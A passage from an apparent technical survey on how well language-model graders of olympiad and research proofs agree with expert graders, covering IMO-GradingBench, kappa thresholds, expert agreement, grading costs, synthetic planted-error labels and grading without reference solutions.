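IMO-GradingBench contains 1,000 human-graded solutions to the 30 advanced problems. A model sorts each solution into one of four classes: correct (7 points), almost correct (4 to 6), partial (1 to 3) or incorrect (0). For the error column, these classes are scored as 7, 6, 1 and 0 points, respectively. The errors were published as percentages of the scale and are converted to points here.

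| Model | Right class | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 54.0% | 1.4 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 52.5% | 1.4 points |
| Gemini Deep Think (IMO Gold) | 50.2% | 1.3 points |
| o4-mini | 47.3% | 1.8 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.3% | 2.1 points |

The four classes are about the same size, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time, and o3's accuracy of 54.0% corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.39. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model on which ProofAutoGrader runs, came last, with a kappa of about 0.26. The two measures again rank different models first. Confusing a 7 with a 6 lowers accuracy as much as confusing a 7 with a 0, but it adds one point of error instead of seven.

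Averaging explains much of the contrast. Suppose that a grader's errors on single proofs have a standard deviation of 2 points and are independent of each other. The error in a model's average over 30 problems then has a standard deviation of

2/√30 ≈ 0.37 points

or about 5.2% of the maximum score. The experts' scores for the 14 models on the advanced set ranged from 2.9% to 65.7%, with a standard deviation of about 16.5 percentage points. With errors of that size, the expected correlation is roughly

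16.5/√(16.5² + 5.2²) ≈ 0.95

The measured value was 0.93. Even errors of 3 points per proof would allow a correlation of about 0.90.

The correlation also depends on how widely the models' scores are spread. Without the strongest model, Gemini Deep Think (IMO Gold), the standard deviation of the experts' scores falls to about 10 percentage points, and the expected correlation falls to 0.89 even though the grader has not changed.

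ProofAutoGrader also receives a reference solution and guidelines, while the models in IMO-GradingBench had only the problem and the candidate solution. Luong and colleagues give this difference and averaging as the two reasons for the contrast. Because both changed at once, the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

A third likely reason is the choice of proofs. Twelve of the 14 models scored below 25% on the advanced problems, so an ordinary sample of their work includes many proofs that deserve almost no marks. In IMO-GradingBench, about half the solutions belong to the two middle classes, where even a careful grader can easily choose the neighbouring class. The 54.0% fairly measures how well o3 grades this mixture, but it probably understates how often o3 would grade a typical model's proofs correctly.

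### Errors that averaging leaves behind

Averaging over more problems does not reduce a bias that affects every score. If a grader gives every proof one point too many, each model's average is one point too high, or 14% of the maximum, whether the benchmark has 30 problems or 3,000.

A bias that differs between models can also distort a ranking. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, o3 had almost no overall bias as a grader, but it scored its own proofs 0.37 points too low on average and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.31 points too high. This would shift the gap between the two models by 0.68 points, almost 10% of the maximum score. Each model had written 145 proofs, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The overall bias therefore doesn't show whether a grader is suitable for comparing models.

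Errors can also be partly shared. Suppose that a grader's errors on any two proofs by the same model have a correlation of k, perhaps because it likes the model's style. If the errors on single proofs have a standard deviation of s, the error in an average over n proofs has a standard deviation of

s·√(k + (1 − k)/n)

With s = 2, n = 30 and k = 0.1, this is 0.72 points, about twice the figure for independent errors. Adding more problems would help little, because the error can't fall below 0.63 points. Nobody would notice a correlation of 0.1 when reading a few dozen grades.

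The 2026 IMO provided an example of a shared error. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system built on Nemotron models that officially took part and scored 30 points out of 42, one more than it needed for a gold medal. The system's internal verifier and a separate model-based evaluation agreed closely throughout the run. Both gave credit to the proofs of Problems 3 and 6, but the official graders awarded each proof one point. The paper attributes this to a "shared blind spot" in model-based verification.

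The paper also treats the close match between the two evaluations as a sign that the internal verifier can reliably stand in for independent evaluation. The two failures are a reason to doubt this. Two language models can agree because they are both right or because they make the same mistake. No measure of their agreement can show which, so agreement with another model should not count as validation.

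### The 0.70 threshold

Researchers often want a single number above which a grader is good enough. Ospanov and colleagues use a minimum quadratic weighted kappa of 0.70, a threshold from educational testing. They cite *Establishing Standards of Best Practice in Automated Scoring* (Wood, Yao and colleagues, 2021), a review published by the testing company ACT. The review traces the threshold to a 2012 framework by Williamson, Xi and Breyer, which describes practice at another testing company, ETS.

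Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023) explain in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* that 0.70 corresponds to attributing roughly half of the variance in scores to the scoring model and the rest to error, since 0.7² is 0.49. The choice of half is arbitrary, and the argument works for a correlation but not necessarily for kappa.

A grader can even pass the 0.70 threshold when every score it gives is two points too high. Suppose the experts give half of the proofs 0 and the other half 5, and the generous grader from the first table gives them 2 and 7. The mean squared difference is 4, and both sets of scores have a variance of 6.25, so the quadratic weighted kappa is 1 − 4/(6.25 + 6.25 + 4), or 0.76. The grader passes although it gives full marks to half of the proofs, all of which the experts scored 5.

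The example is extreme, but testing companies have seen milder versions of the problem. Wood and colleagues quote a 2014 report by the publisher McGraw-Hill, which found that a scoring program's quadratic weighted kappa could be high while its exact agreement with humans was comparatively low. The program usually gave scores next to the right one.

Kappa also depends on how spread out the experts' scores are. Suppose a grader has no bias, the same spread of scores as the experts and a root mean squared error of 1.3 points. Its quadratic weighted kappa is 0.89 if the experts' scores have a standard deviation of 2.8, as they might when most proofs are either complete or worthless. If most proofs are nearly right and the standard deviation is only 1.5, kappa drops from well above the threshold to 0.62, which is below it, even though the error is the same size. This may partly explain why Qwen3.5-27B's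 kappa was so much lower on planted errors than on ordinary olympiad proofs.

Testing companies don't rely on the threshold alone. Wood and colleagues list it with four other limits:

- The difference between the average automated score and the average human score should be at most 0.15 standard deviations.
- The standard deviation of the human scores should be between two thirds and one and a half times that of the automated scores.
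- The quadratic weighted kappa between the program and a human should be at most 0.10 below the kappa between two humans.
- Exact agreement should be at most 5.125 percentage points below the agreement between two humans.

These limits can change the verdict on a grader. With ProofGrader's prompt, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a kappa of 0.66 on the planted errors, compared with 0.76 for two experts. That kappa misses the 0.70 threshold but just meets the limit relative to humans. The grader fails on bias, because its scores were 0.71 points too low on average. Standard deviations on a scale from 0 to 7 can hardly exceed 3.5, so the largest bias the limit could allow is about 0.53 points.

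Even the full set of limits comes from a setting where a single score matters little. In the English test that Casabianca and colleagues studied, the item whose automated scores they altered was worth 2 of 43 points, so a wrong score on it barely changes a student's total. The closest equivalent in mathematics is a benchmark that averages many proofs, where a kappa of 0.70 is a reasonable first threshold. If the experts' scores have a standard deviation of 2.8 and the grader matches their average and spread, that kappa means a root mean squared error of about 2.2 points. An error of that size is tolerable in an average over 30 problems if the errors are independent, but it is far too large for telling a student whether one proof deserves a 7 or a 5.

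ETS researchers have also proposed a different statistic, the proportional reduction in mean squared error. It measures how well an automated score predicts the average that a response would get from many human raters:

1 − (mean squared error in predicting that average)/(variance of that average)

The proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE) equals 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a grader that does no better than giving every response the overall average. Unlike kappa, it doesn't penalise a grader for random errors in the human scores it is compared with. To calculate it, researchers need two or more human scores for at least some responses. Casabianca and colleagues mention an item that looked ready for use by the usual measures, with a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.86 and a standardised difference in averages of 0.01, but had a PRMSE of only 0.25. They also note that nobody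 had yet established a threshold for PRMSE.

### The figures that a validation should report

No single measure serves all three uses, but a short list covers them:

- **The four counts of passes and fails, with the pass mark.** Anyone can calculate the leniency rate, J, kappa and accuracy from these, and the methods for correcting a pass rate need them too.
- **For partial credit, the bias, the mean absolute error and the quadratic weighted kappa, with the standard deviation of the experts' scores.** The kappa is hard to interpret without the standard deviation.
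- **The same figures for a grader that gives every proof the same mark, and for a second expert.** These show how much the grader gains by reading the proofs and how much improvement one could reasonably ask for. The two experts in the planted-error test by Ospanov and colleagues gave exactly the same score only 58% of the time, so 58% would not be a bad result for a grader there.
- **The bias or error rates for each model separately, if the grader will compare models.** A correlation across models can be added, together with the number of models, the number of problems and the spread of the experts' scores.

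It is even better to publish both the expert's and the grader's scores for every proof. Readers can then calculate whichever measure they need, which they can't do from a correlation alone.

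## How well experts agree with one another, and what their grading costs

Experts sometimes disagree when grading proofs. If two experts differ on one proof in ten, a model that differs from one of them equally often may be as good a judge as the other expert. An automated grader's agreement with experts is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the experts graded and how closely they agreed with one another.

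### The Open Proof Corpus

For *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 judges marked 5,062 proofs in four weeks. Six language models had written the proofs for 1,010 competition problems. All the judges had taken part in the IMO or reached the last stage of their country's selection for it. About 84% of the problems were at high-school level, and the rest came from undergraduate competitions.

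The judges passed or failed each proof and gave a short reason. They passed a proof if it would have earned at least 5 points out of 7, a lower bar than the 6 or 7 points that other studies require. They accepted an easily repaired slip in a calculation or a missing edge case with an easy proof. They failed proofs that called a step trivial when it wasn't obvious, left out heavy algebra, or generalised from a pattern without proving it. By these rules, 43% of the proofs were correct.

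Four experienced judges tried out the rules on about 300 proofs, and the team rewrote the instructions wherever they turned out to be ambiguous. Judges could decline to grade a proof or mark their verdict as uncertain, and they marked fewer than 3% of verdicts as uncertain.

Two judges graded about 10% of the corpus, and they agreed on 90.4% of those proofs, with a margin of error of 2.6 points. If each judge is wrong with probability p, independently of the other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

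0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

This gives p ≈ 5%. Since the judges were unsure of fewer than 3% of the proofs, they must have been sure of some marks they got wrong. Most disagreements arose because one judge overlooked an error, which clearer instructions could not have prevented. The true error rate may be higher than 5%, because two judges who overlook the same subtle error agree on the wrong mark.

After the first several hundred proofs, the judges also saw a summary by the model o4-mini, which listed possible faults but gave no verdict. They reported that the summaries made them faster and better at finding errors. The summaries could also have biased their verdicts towards o4-mini's, which would make similar models look better when later tested on the corpus. To check for this, Dekoninck and colleagues had o4-mini grade proofs and compared how often it agreed with the judges before and after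 the summaries were introduced. They found no significant difference and concluded that the summaries had caused no bias.

The test is too weak for that conclusion. It had only several hundred proofs from the earlier period, so it could easily miss a shift of three points. The mix of problems also changed over time, because the team added more international competitions when the models did well on national ones. If the summaries helped judges catch errors that o4-mini had noticed, agreement with o4-mini should have risen a little even without bias. Showing the summaries for a random half of the proofs would have been a much better test. The team did leave the summaries out of the experiment where o4-mini chose the best of several proofs, since a bias could have distorted its results directly.

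### How other teams made their scores

The table compares four sets of expert scores. The agreement figures are from before the experts discussed their differences.

| Scores from | Experts | Proofs with two graders | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dekoninck and colleagues | 13 | About 10% | 90.4% on pass or fail |
| Ma and colleagues | 5 | 41% | 87.5% within one point of 7 |
| Ospanov and colleagues | 2 | All 48 | 58% exact, 85% within one point |
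| *QEDBENCH* | 48 | As many as possible | No figure in the main text |

In the calibration phase that Ma and colleagues ran first, two experts independently scored 108 solutions, discussed their differences and passed the resulting rules on to the other experts. In the main grading, two experts discussed a proof again only if their scores were more than one point apart. They then had to agree on whether it was incorrect (0), partial (1 to 3), nearly complete (4 to 6) or correct (7).

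The experts' 87.5% agreement is a useful standard for ProofGrader, which came within one point of the expert score on 77.7% of the proofs. By this measure, ProofGrader does not yet match an expert as closely as a second expert does. The comparison is rough because the experts double-graded all the problems from 2025 and from two regional olympiads, but not the Putnam problems or the older IMO and USAMO ones. They also worked in the same meeting rooms, which may have made their scores more alike.

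Agreement also depends on how hard the proofs are to grade. Ma and colleagues ran ProofGrader on proofs by two small models, and it came within one point of the expert score 93.1% of the time. That is higher than the human figure of 87.5%, but about 70% of the proofs deserved 0, and anyone can easily spot a worthless proof. A fair comparison requires the automated grader and a second expert to score the same proofs.

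The two experts on the planted-error set had a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.76, which is surprisingly low given that their scores had a correlation of 0.89 and nearly equal averages. If Ospanov and colleagues calculated all three figures from the pooled scores, one expert's scores must have been about 1.8 times as spread out as the other's. They may instead have calculated kappa another way, such as problem by problem. The differences between the experts' scores are easier to interpret, and they exceeded two points on only three of the 48 solutions.

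*QEDBENCH* had the most demanding protocol. Its experts graded only problems from fields in which they had published. For each proof, they gave a score, a justification and a copy with the errors marked. GPT-5.2 Pro drafted the rubrics, but the experts revised them to match their own standards.

The team had a third expert settle disagreements, which should remove most individual oversights. If each expert misjudges about 5% of proofs, independently of the others, the majority of three misjudges only about 0.7%. The third expert reads only the roughly 10% of proofs on which the first two disagree, so the average proof needs about 2.1 readings. The gain in accuracy will be smaller in practice, because some errors are hard for everyone to see.

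### Why a perfect grader would not score 100%

Suppose that a grader is always right and that the expert scores are wrong 5% of the time. The grader then agrees with the experts on only 95% of the proofs, and every disagreement counts against it. More generally, if the experts are wrong with probability p and the grader with probability q, and their errors are independent, they agree on a share

(1 − p)(1 − q) + pq

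of the proofs. With p at 5%, this equals 0.95 − 0.9q.

This helps in assessing the claim by Dekoninck and colleagues that language models are human-level judges. On 292 test proofs, GPT-5 agreed with the human judges 89.3% of the time in a single run and 90.8% when it took the majority of five runs. The formula turns these figures into error rates of about 6.3% and 4.7%, compared with 5% for a human judge. The claim is therefore reasonable for GPT-5 on these proofs, although the margin of error is about four points either way. Most of the other models were clearly worse. For example, the same calculation gives an error rate of about 13% for a single run of o3.

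Expert errors also inflate the leniency rate. The *QEDBENCH* experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. Suppose one expert had read each proof and been wrong 5% of the time in either direction. Out of every 100 proofs, the experts would have wrongly failed about 3.5 and rightly failed about 29. A perfect grader would pass the wrongly failed proofs, so it would seem to pass 11% of the flawed ones. With the majority of three experts, the figure would be about 1.5%. Measuring a leniency rate below 10% therefore requires expert scores that are more accurate than a single reading is likely to provide.

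Expert error can explain only part of the leniency that *QEDBENCH* found. GPT-5.2 Pro passed 38% of the flawed proofs and disagreed with the experts on about 18% of all proofs. If expert error explained every disagreement, the experts would have been wrong about roughly 18% of the proofs, which is unlikely because specialists graded them and a third expert settled disputes.

The two experts on the planted-error set, scoring from 0 to 7, had a root mean squared difference of 1.09 points. If both made independent errors of the same typical size, that size was 1.09/√2, or about 0.77 points, and a perfect grader would still differ from either expert by that much. With ProofGrader's prompt, the best of the four models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had a root mean squared error of 2.14 points. Removing the expert's part leaves √(2.14² − 0.77²), or about 2.0 points, so disagreement between experts does not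 explain why the models did badly on this test.

### Can a model replace one of the experts?

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn the comparison with a second expert into a formal test. It needs at least three people who have labelled the same items. It leaves out each person in turn and compares how well that person and the model agree with the others:

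1. Leave out one expert.
2. For each proof, find the share of the remaining experts who gave the same mark as the model, and the share who gave the same mark as the left-out expert. For numerical scores, use the distance from the others' scores instead.
3. Count how often the model does at least as well as the left-out expert, and how often the expert does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
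4. Subtract the model's share from the expert's share to get a gap d, and test whether d is significantly below an allowance ε, which reflects how much cheaper the model is.
5. Repeat for every expert, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

The test in step 4 uses the statistic

t = (d − ε) / (s/√n)

where n is the number of proofs and s is the standard deviation of the differences on single proofs.

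Suppose that three experts mark 100 proofs. When the third is left out, the model does better than that expert on 12 proofs, worse on 8, and ties on 80. The model does at least as well as the expert on 92% of proofs, and the expert does at least as well as the model on 88%. This makes d −0.04, and s is about 0.45. With no allowance, t is −0.9, which is too close to zero to show that the model is better. With an allowance ε of 0.1, t is −3.1, and the model wins easily. The choice of ε can decide the result, so researchers should fix it in advance.

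Calderon and colleagues applied the test to ten sets of language and image tasks, and at least one model passed on nine of them with at least one prompt. They compared models by averaging the shares from step 3. This average estimates how often a model does at least as well as a randomly chosen person.

I think this test is poorly suited to proofs because it treats agreement with the other experts as the goal, but a proof is valid or invalid whatever most people think. If two experts overlook a false lemma and the third catches it, the test rates the third expert below a model that also missed it. In the Open Proof Corpus, most disagreements were of this kind. It would be better to let the experts settle their differences first, then compare the model's mark and each expert's original mark with the final verdict. This would still slightly favour the experts, because their original marks help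 determine the verdict.

The other problem is that a useless grader can pass the basic version when most proofs are correct. Suppose that 90% are correct and each expert is wrong 5% of the time. A grader that marks every proof correct without reading it would do worse than the left-out expert on about 8.6% of the proofs and better on about 4.1%. This 4.5-point gap is within an allowance of 0.1, so the grader would pass if the test covered enough proofs. A study of proofs by strong solvers would need the modified version that Calderon and colleagues describe for unbalanced labels.

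The newer *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) avoids the second problem. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items, takes at least three human labels for each, and replaces one of them with the model's. It then compares Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, with and without the replacement. By default, the model passes if disagreement rises by no more than about a tenth in at least 95% of the samples. In the example above, the grader that passes everything would lower alpha from about 0.61 to 0.26 on a panel of three, so it would clearly fail.

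The newer test allows different people to label different items, so it suits large projects where no one reads every item. Omar and colleagues applied it to 18 models on 20 data sets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 35% of the 201 combinations tested with a standard prompt, and in 47% with the best prompt for each. Whether a model could replace a person depended mainly on the task, so the test would still need to be run on proofs.

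Both tests need at least three human labels per item, but the proof collections in the table usually have one or two. Collecting the extra labels would be expensive.

### Hours and pay

The 48 experts of *QEDBENCH* spent more than 1,000 hours on about 1,360 proofs, or about 21 hours per expert and 44 minutes per proof. If two experts read nearly every proof, each reading took about 22 minutes. At that rate, a replacement test in which three experts each read 100 such proofs would take about 110 hours.

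Grading for the Open Proof Corpus was probably faster. Its 13 judges made about 5,600 judgments in four weeks, counting proofs marked by two judges twice. Even if they had all worked 40 hours a week, they would have averaged only about 22 minutes per judgment, and they probably didn't all work full time. Their job was also easier, since most of the problems were at high-school level and they only had to pass or fail each proof.

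Published pay rates are hard to find. Ma and colleagues say they paid their experts fairly but don't give an amount. For the planted-error set, the researchers did the work themselves between January and April 2026. At an assumed rate of $50 an hour, the *QEDBENCH* grading would have cost at least $50,000, or about $37 per proof. Dekoninck and colleagues report that running GPT-5 on their 292 test proofs cost $117.77, or about 40 cents per proof. Qwen3-235B-A22B, an open-weight model, cost $3.79 for the whole set, and a single run agreed with the judges on 81.8% of the proofs.

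Grading also takes a good deal of work beyond the hours experts spend marking. The Open Proof Corpus needed a coordinator to review disagreements and keep the judges motivated, and a developer to build and maintain the grading website. Before Ma and colleagues could use a model to draft their marking schemes, two experts had to rate its trial drafts in two rounds, on 18 problems and then on 36.

Researchers can, however, reuse the same labels. Dekoninck and colleagues used 1,733 of their labels to train a grader based on an 8-billion-parameter model. Its single-run agreement with the judges rose from 70.7% to 83.8%, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 85.4%. However, the test proofs came from the same source as the training proofs.

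### Cheaper labels from planted errors

Another way to save expert time is to decide the score first and then write a solution that deserves it. Ospanov and colleagues automated this with a pipeline called TROJAN, which produced the training data for their graders. Its inputs are a problem, a reference solution, a marking scheme and a target score for each item in the scheme.

1. Claude Opus 4.6 writes a flawed version of the reference solution, using one human-made example as a guide. It can closely paraphrase the parts that should earn full marks, and it plants errors in the parts that should lose points.
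2. The same model, with a different prompt, looks for the errors, decides whether they match the target scores and suggests changes.
3. The model revises the solution and checks it again. It stops once the check has succeeded twice in a row, or after five rounds.

The target score then serves as the label, so no expert has to grade the solution. Two experts graded a sample of 50 solutions to check how good these labels are.

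| Comparison | Same score | Within one point | Within two points | Root mean squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned score and experts | 67% | 83% | 90% | 1.20 |
| One expert and the other | 51% | 100% | 100% | 0.70 |

The assigned scores matched the experts' scores exactly more often than the experts matched each other. But one in ten assigned scores differed from the experts' by more than two points, while the experts never differed from each other by more than one. In those cases, the planted error was presumably much more or less serious than intended. If all the scoring errors are independent, an expert's score is typically off by about 0.5 points and an assigned score by about 1.1.

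The audit is also a better guide than the earlier tests the researchers used to tune the pipeline. They tried 13 combinations of settings and had experts grade ten solutions for each. The best combination had a kappa of 0.88, but the audit gave 0.78. Luck probably raised the earlier figure, since each combination was tested on only ten solutions.

Labels of this quality can be good enough for training, where some noise is tolerable, and for a first comparison of graders. On solutions to the same six USAMO problems, the models' results on the synthetic and human-made sets had a correlation of 0.89. But the synthetic errors were somewhat easier to grade, with kappa 0.07 higher on average than for the human-made ones, although DeepSeek-V4-Flash had more trouble with the synthetic set.

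Planted errors also bear little resemblance to the mistakes solvers make. The judges of the Open Proof Corpus saw models reverse inequalities without justification, confuse angles in geometry and generalise from a few small cases. In more than 15 solutions, Gemini 2.5 Pro cited the same geometry problem from the 2004 IMO shortlist. It always did so when it seemed to be stuck, often on questions that had nothing to do with geometry. A model that rewrites an official solution to lose two points is unlikely to produce errors like these.

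TROJAN also needs a reference solution and a marking scheme, so it can't supply labels for new theorems. Because the correct parts of its solutions follow the reference, its labels can't show whether a grader would wrongly fail a valid proof that uses a different approach.

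## Whether a grader can judge a proof without a reference solution

Most of the best results for automated graders came from graders that were given a reference solution, a marking scheme or both. Olympiads supply this material, but it doesn't exist for a theorem that has just been proved for the first time, so the grader has only the problem, the proof and whatever the model learned in training.

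### What the reference material contributes

Ma and colleagues had six base models grade the same 435 olympiad proofs with and without each kind of material. The table gives the mean absolute error, in points out of 7.

| Base model | Scheme and reference | Scheme only | Reference only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.96 | 1.07 | 1.33 | 1.68 |
| GPT-5 | 1.06 | 1.02 | 1.40 | 1.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.34 | 1.14 | 1.91 | 2.11 |
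| o4-mini | 1.37 | 1.23 | 1.50 | 1.91 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.36 | 1.30 | 2.74 | 2.84 |
| GPT-4o | 2.20 | 1.83 | 2.37 | 3.00 |

Without reference material, every model was too generous, by an average of 0.9 points for o3 to 2.6 for GPT-4o. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o had larger errors than a grader that gave every proof 0, which would have had an error of about 2.4 because the experts' average score was about 2.4.

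The marking scheme helped more than the reference solution did, and five of the six models did best with the scheme alone. Adding the reference solution to the scheme raised the average score each model gave by 0.3 to 0.8 points. This helped o3, which had been scoring 0.38 points too low, but most of the others were already scoring too high. The "scheme only" column doesn't show how well the models would grade new mathematics, because the schemes come from the reference solutions and so contain the main steps of a correct proof.

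The schemes also look more useful than they would be elsewhere, because the experts graded with the same ones. With the reference solution and a new scheme, o3's error was 1.16 when Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the scheme and 1.20 when o3 did, so a new scheme gives less than half of the original's benefit. It may still be good enough for ranking, since o3 ranked the three proofs of each problem about as well with Gemini's new schemes as before (a Kendall's tau of 0.515, compared with 0.502).

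### Bad proofs gain the most

Without the material, o3 overrated proofs that the experts had scored 0 to 2 by 1.7 points on average, but it gave proofs that the experts had scored 5 to 7 about 0.8 points less than it did with the material. Its scores for good and bad proofs therefore moved closer together, and subtracting a fixed amount from every score would not separate them again.

Without the reference material, the grader can miss a serious error. It rated one of o3's own proofs, for a problem from the 2022 Putnam competition, as essentially correct and gave it 7 points. With the reference material, it found that a key inequality fails for some values and gave the same proof 1 point. Ma and colleagues read the 20 proofs on which the two versions of the grader differed most, by at least four points. In 80% of them, a sophisticated presentation hid a fundamental logical error.

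Removing the reference material increases grading error the most when few of the proofs are good. Ma and colleagues also collected proofs by two small models, and most of these proofs deserved 0. On them, o3's error was 0.49 points with reference material and 1.76 without it, about twice the 0.85 error from giving every proof 0. DeepSeek-R1's error rose from 0.75 to 3.65. This matters for open problems, where most attempts fail and a grader is needed mainly to reject them.

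The material made much less difference on the planted errors. Ospanov and colleagues found that it raised quadratic weighted kappa by only 0.06 on average when they took the most frequent of 16 scores. The best kappa without it was 0.53, far below the two experts' 0.76. Some small models, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B, agreed better with the experts without the material. They often could not follow the reference solution and made things up.

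The small average gain is probably due to how the test was built. When a proof nearly copies the reference solution, comparing the two confirms almost everything in the proof. But an ordinary failed proof is missing large parts, and a reference solution makes those gaps obvious.

A grader without a reference solution can be too harsh rather than too lenient. With its reasoning phase switched off, Qwen3.5-27B scored the planted-error solutions 1.54 points too high with the reference material and 3.40 points too low without it. Training on synthetic errors changed the bias without the material to +0.21 points, but kappa rose only from −0.11 to 0.06.

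### Does a grader have to be able to solve the problem?

A grader without a reference solution might work out its own proof and compare the submitted proof with it. If so, it should grade badly on problems it cannot solve. Ma and colleagues found that o3, grading without reference material, overrated proofs by 1.4 points on average on problems where its own proof had earned 2 points or fewer. They conclude that difficulty in solving a problem directly impairs grading.

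This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the 1.4 points could come entirely from the quality of the proofs. When o3 can't solve a problem, the other models' proofs of it are usually bad too, and o3 overrates bad proofs in general by 1.7 points. Separating the two explanations requires comparing o3's grades on equally bad proofs of problems it can and can't solve.

Son, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, avoid most of this difficulty. They collected 70 research-level questions from university faculty and chose nine model-written solutions to each, four correct and five wrong, so the mix is the same for easy and hard questions. They measured a question's difficulty for a model by how often the model failed to solve it in 64 attempts, then asked the same model to score the nine solutions. The gap between its average scores for correct and wrong solutions shrank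 sharply as the questions got harder, but some gap remained even on questions the model almost never solved.

Being able to solve a problem therefore seems to matter for grading it, though it isn't strictly necessary, since finding a mistake can be easier than finding a proof. Ospanov and colleagues suggest that a grader could first draft an outline of the expected proof and use it in place of a reference. The result casts doubt on this remedy, because the outline is likely to be wrong on the problems where a reference is most needed.

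### Testing a solution on related problems

Son and colleagues propose a way to score a solution without directly judging whether it is correct. A correct solution should contain a method that also works on similar problems, while a wrong one should mislead anyone who copies it. Their method, Consequence-Based Utility, has four steps:

1. Experts write one or two variants of the question that use the same main idea and have known answers.
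2. A model receives the original question and one candidate solution as a worked example.
3. It attempts each variant many times.
4. The candidate's score is the share of attempts that reach the right answer.

With K variants and T attempts at each, the score is

U = (number of correct attempts)/(K·T)

Suppose a model reads candidate A, then attempts each of two variants 32 times, solving one 20 times and the other 12 times. A's score is 32/64, or 0.5. If the model solves them only 5 and 3 times after reading candidate B, B's score is 8/64, or 0.125, so A is more likely to be correct.

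One question asks for a number attached to a symmetry group called D8. The correct solution shows that this number counts certain subsets of the group, called left cells, and gets 11,504. A plausible wrong solution counts the group's irreducible representations instead and gets 170. One variant asks the same question about another group, E7. A model that imitates the wrong solution will count irreducible representations there too, and its answer will not match the known one.

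Son and colleagues compared the method with ordinary grading, in which the same model reads the solution and scores it from 1 to 10. Both methods used 64 runs per solution. The table shows how often the highest-scoring solution was correct and how often a correct solution outscored a wrong one (the AUC, for which guessing gives 50%).

| Model | Top solution correct, ordinary → utility | AUC, ordinary → utility |
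|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 67.2% → 76.3% | 71.4% → 79.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 72.1% → 74.6% | 69.0% → 79.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.3% → 75.8% | 65.8% → 76.2% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 62.6% → 73.4% | 69.5% → 71.4% |

All four models improved, and the utility score also worked much better than ordinary grading on questions that the model could rarely solve. It was also fairer to human-written solutions. When GPT-OSS-120B graded in the ordinary way, the expert's solution outscored the average wrong one on only 49% of questions, compared with 83% with the utility score. The experts' solutions were often terse, and ordinary graders seem to give higher scores to long, conventionally formatted ones.

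The method makes different mistakes, however, and not always fewer. If an above-average score counts as a pass, ordinary grading by Qwen3-235B-A22B passes 90% of the correct model-written solutions and 53% of the wrong ones, for a Youden's J of 0.37. The utility score passes 52% of the correct ones and, across the four models, 8% to 14% of the wrong ones, for a J of about 0.4. For this model, the utility score mainly replaces lenient grading with harsh grading. That can help when most attempts are wrong. The two scores also complement each other. A simple classifier judged 66.7% of solutions correctly with the ordinary score, 72.7% with the utility score and 79.7% with both.

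The variants have to be difficult enough for the worked example to matter, because a wrong example does little harm if the model can solve them anyway. On 77 contest-level problems, ordinary grading by GPT-OSS-20B put a correct solution first 93.5% of the time, and the utility score did so 85.6% of the time. On two sets of questions drawn from research papers, the utility score did better than ordinary grading, at 79% against 43% and 72% against 45%. Models supplied the variants and correctness labels for those two sets, so these results are weaker evidence than those from the expert-written questions.

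A more basic limitation for proofs is that the variants need answers a computer can check, so the method tests whether a solution contains a procedure that works. A solution that asserted without proof that the D8 number counts left cells would help a model with E7 about as much as one that proved it. The method also needs experts. Son and colleagues paid authors about $600 for each question with its variants and solutions. On a new problem, the only variants with known answers may be special cases too easy to be informative.

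### How mathematicians graded First Proof

The First Proof project shows that new mathematics can be hard to grade, even for experts. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions from their own research in February, before publishing the answers. Anyone could submit solutions, and mathematicians discussed them on a message board without assigning formal grades. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, the organisers found some of the solutions nearly impossible to vet. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) also acknowledges that correctness on such problems is hard to establish without expert review.

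*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the second round, which the organisers ran themselves. They recruited 30 referees, three for each of ten new problems. Four AI systems had 24 hours and no human help. The referees met at Harvard for two days in June and graded 39 anonymised solutions, with two or three referees for each. They rated each solution as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected, and an editorial board combined their reports into one verdict per solution. The first two ratings counted as a pass.

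A solution passed if it needed no more than minor revisions. The editors told the referees to count a revision as minor if they would trust a competent mathematician in the field to fix the flaw without anyone reviewing the fix. Poor writing or missing citations alone could not make a correct solution fail. Of the 39 solutions, 17 passed.

The best system was ProofCouncil, built by a team from ETH Zurich, Aarhus University and elsewhere, which calls several models but relies mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro. In *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (*Scientific American*), Howlett (2026) put its score at "six or seven" out of ten because some answers fell on the edge of "accept with minor revisions". Problem 3, which asks for which probabilities p a certain inequality always holds, shows how unclear that boundary can be. ProofCouncil settled some values of p and left others open, but so did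 the problem's authors, and all three referees recommended minor revisions. Stricter referees could reasonably have called the answer incomplete.

A technical failure also made the total uncertain. The editors passed six of ProofCouncil's solutions, but ProofCouncil returned nothing on Problem 6 because of repeated errors on OpenAI's side. GPT-5.5 Pro alone received an "essentially flawless" on that problem, and ProofCouncil had done at least as well as GPT-5.5 Pro on all the others, so Abouzaid and colleagues thought it plausible that ProofCouncil would have passed. First Proof's October announcement credits ProofCouncil with nine correct answers, two more than in June, which implies a June total of seven.

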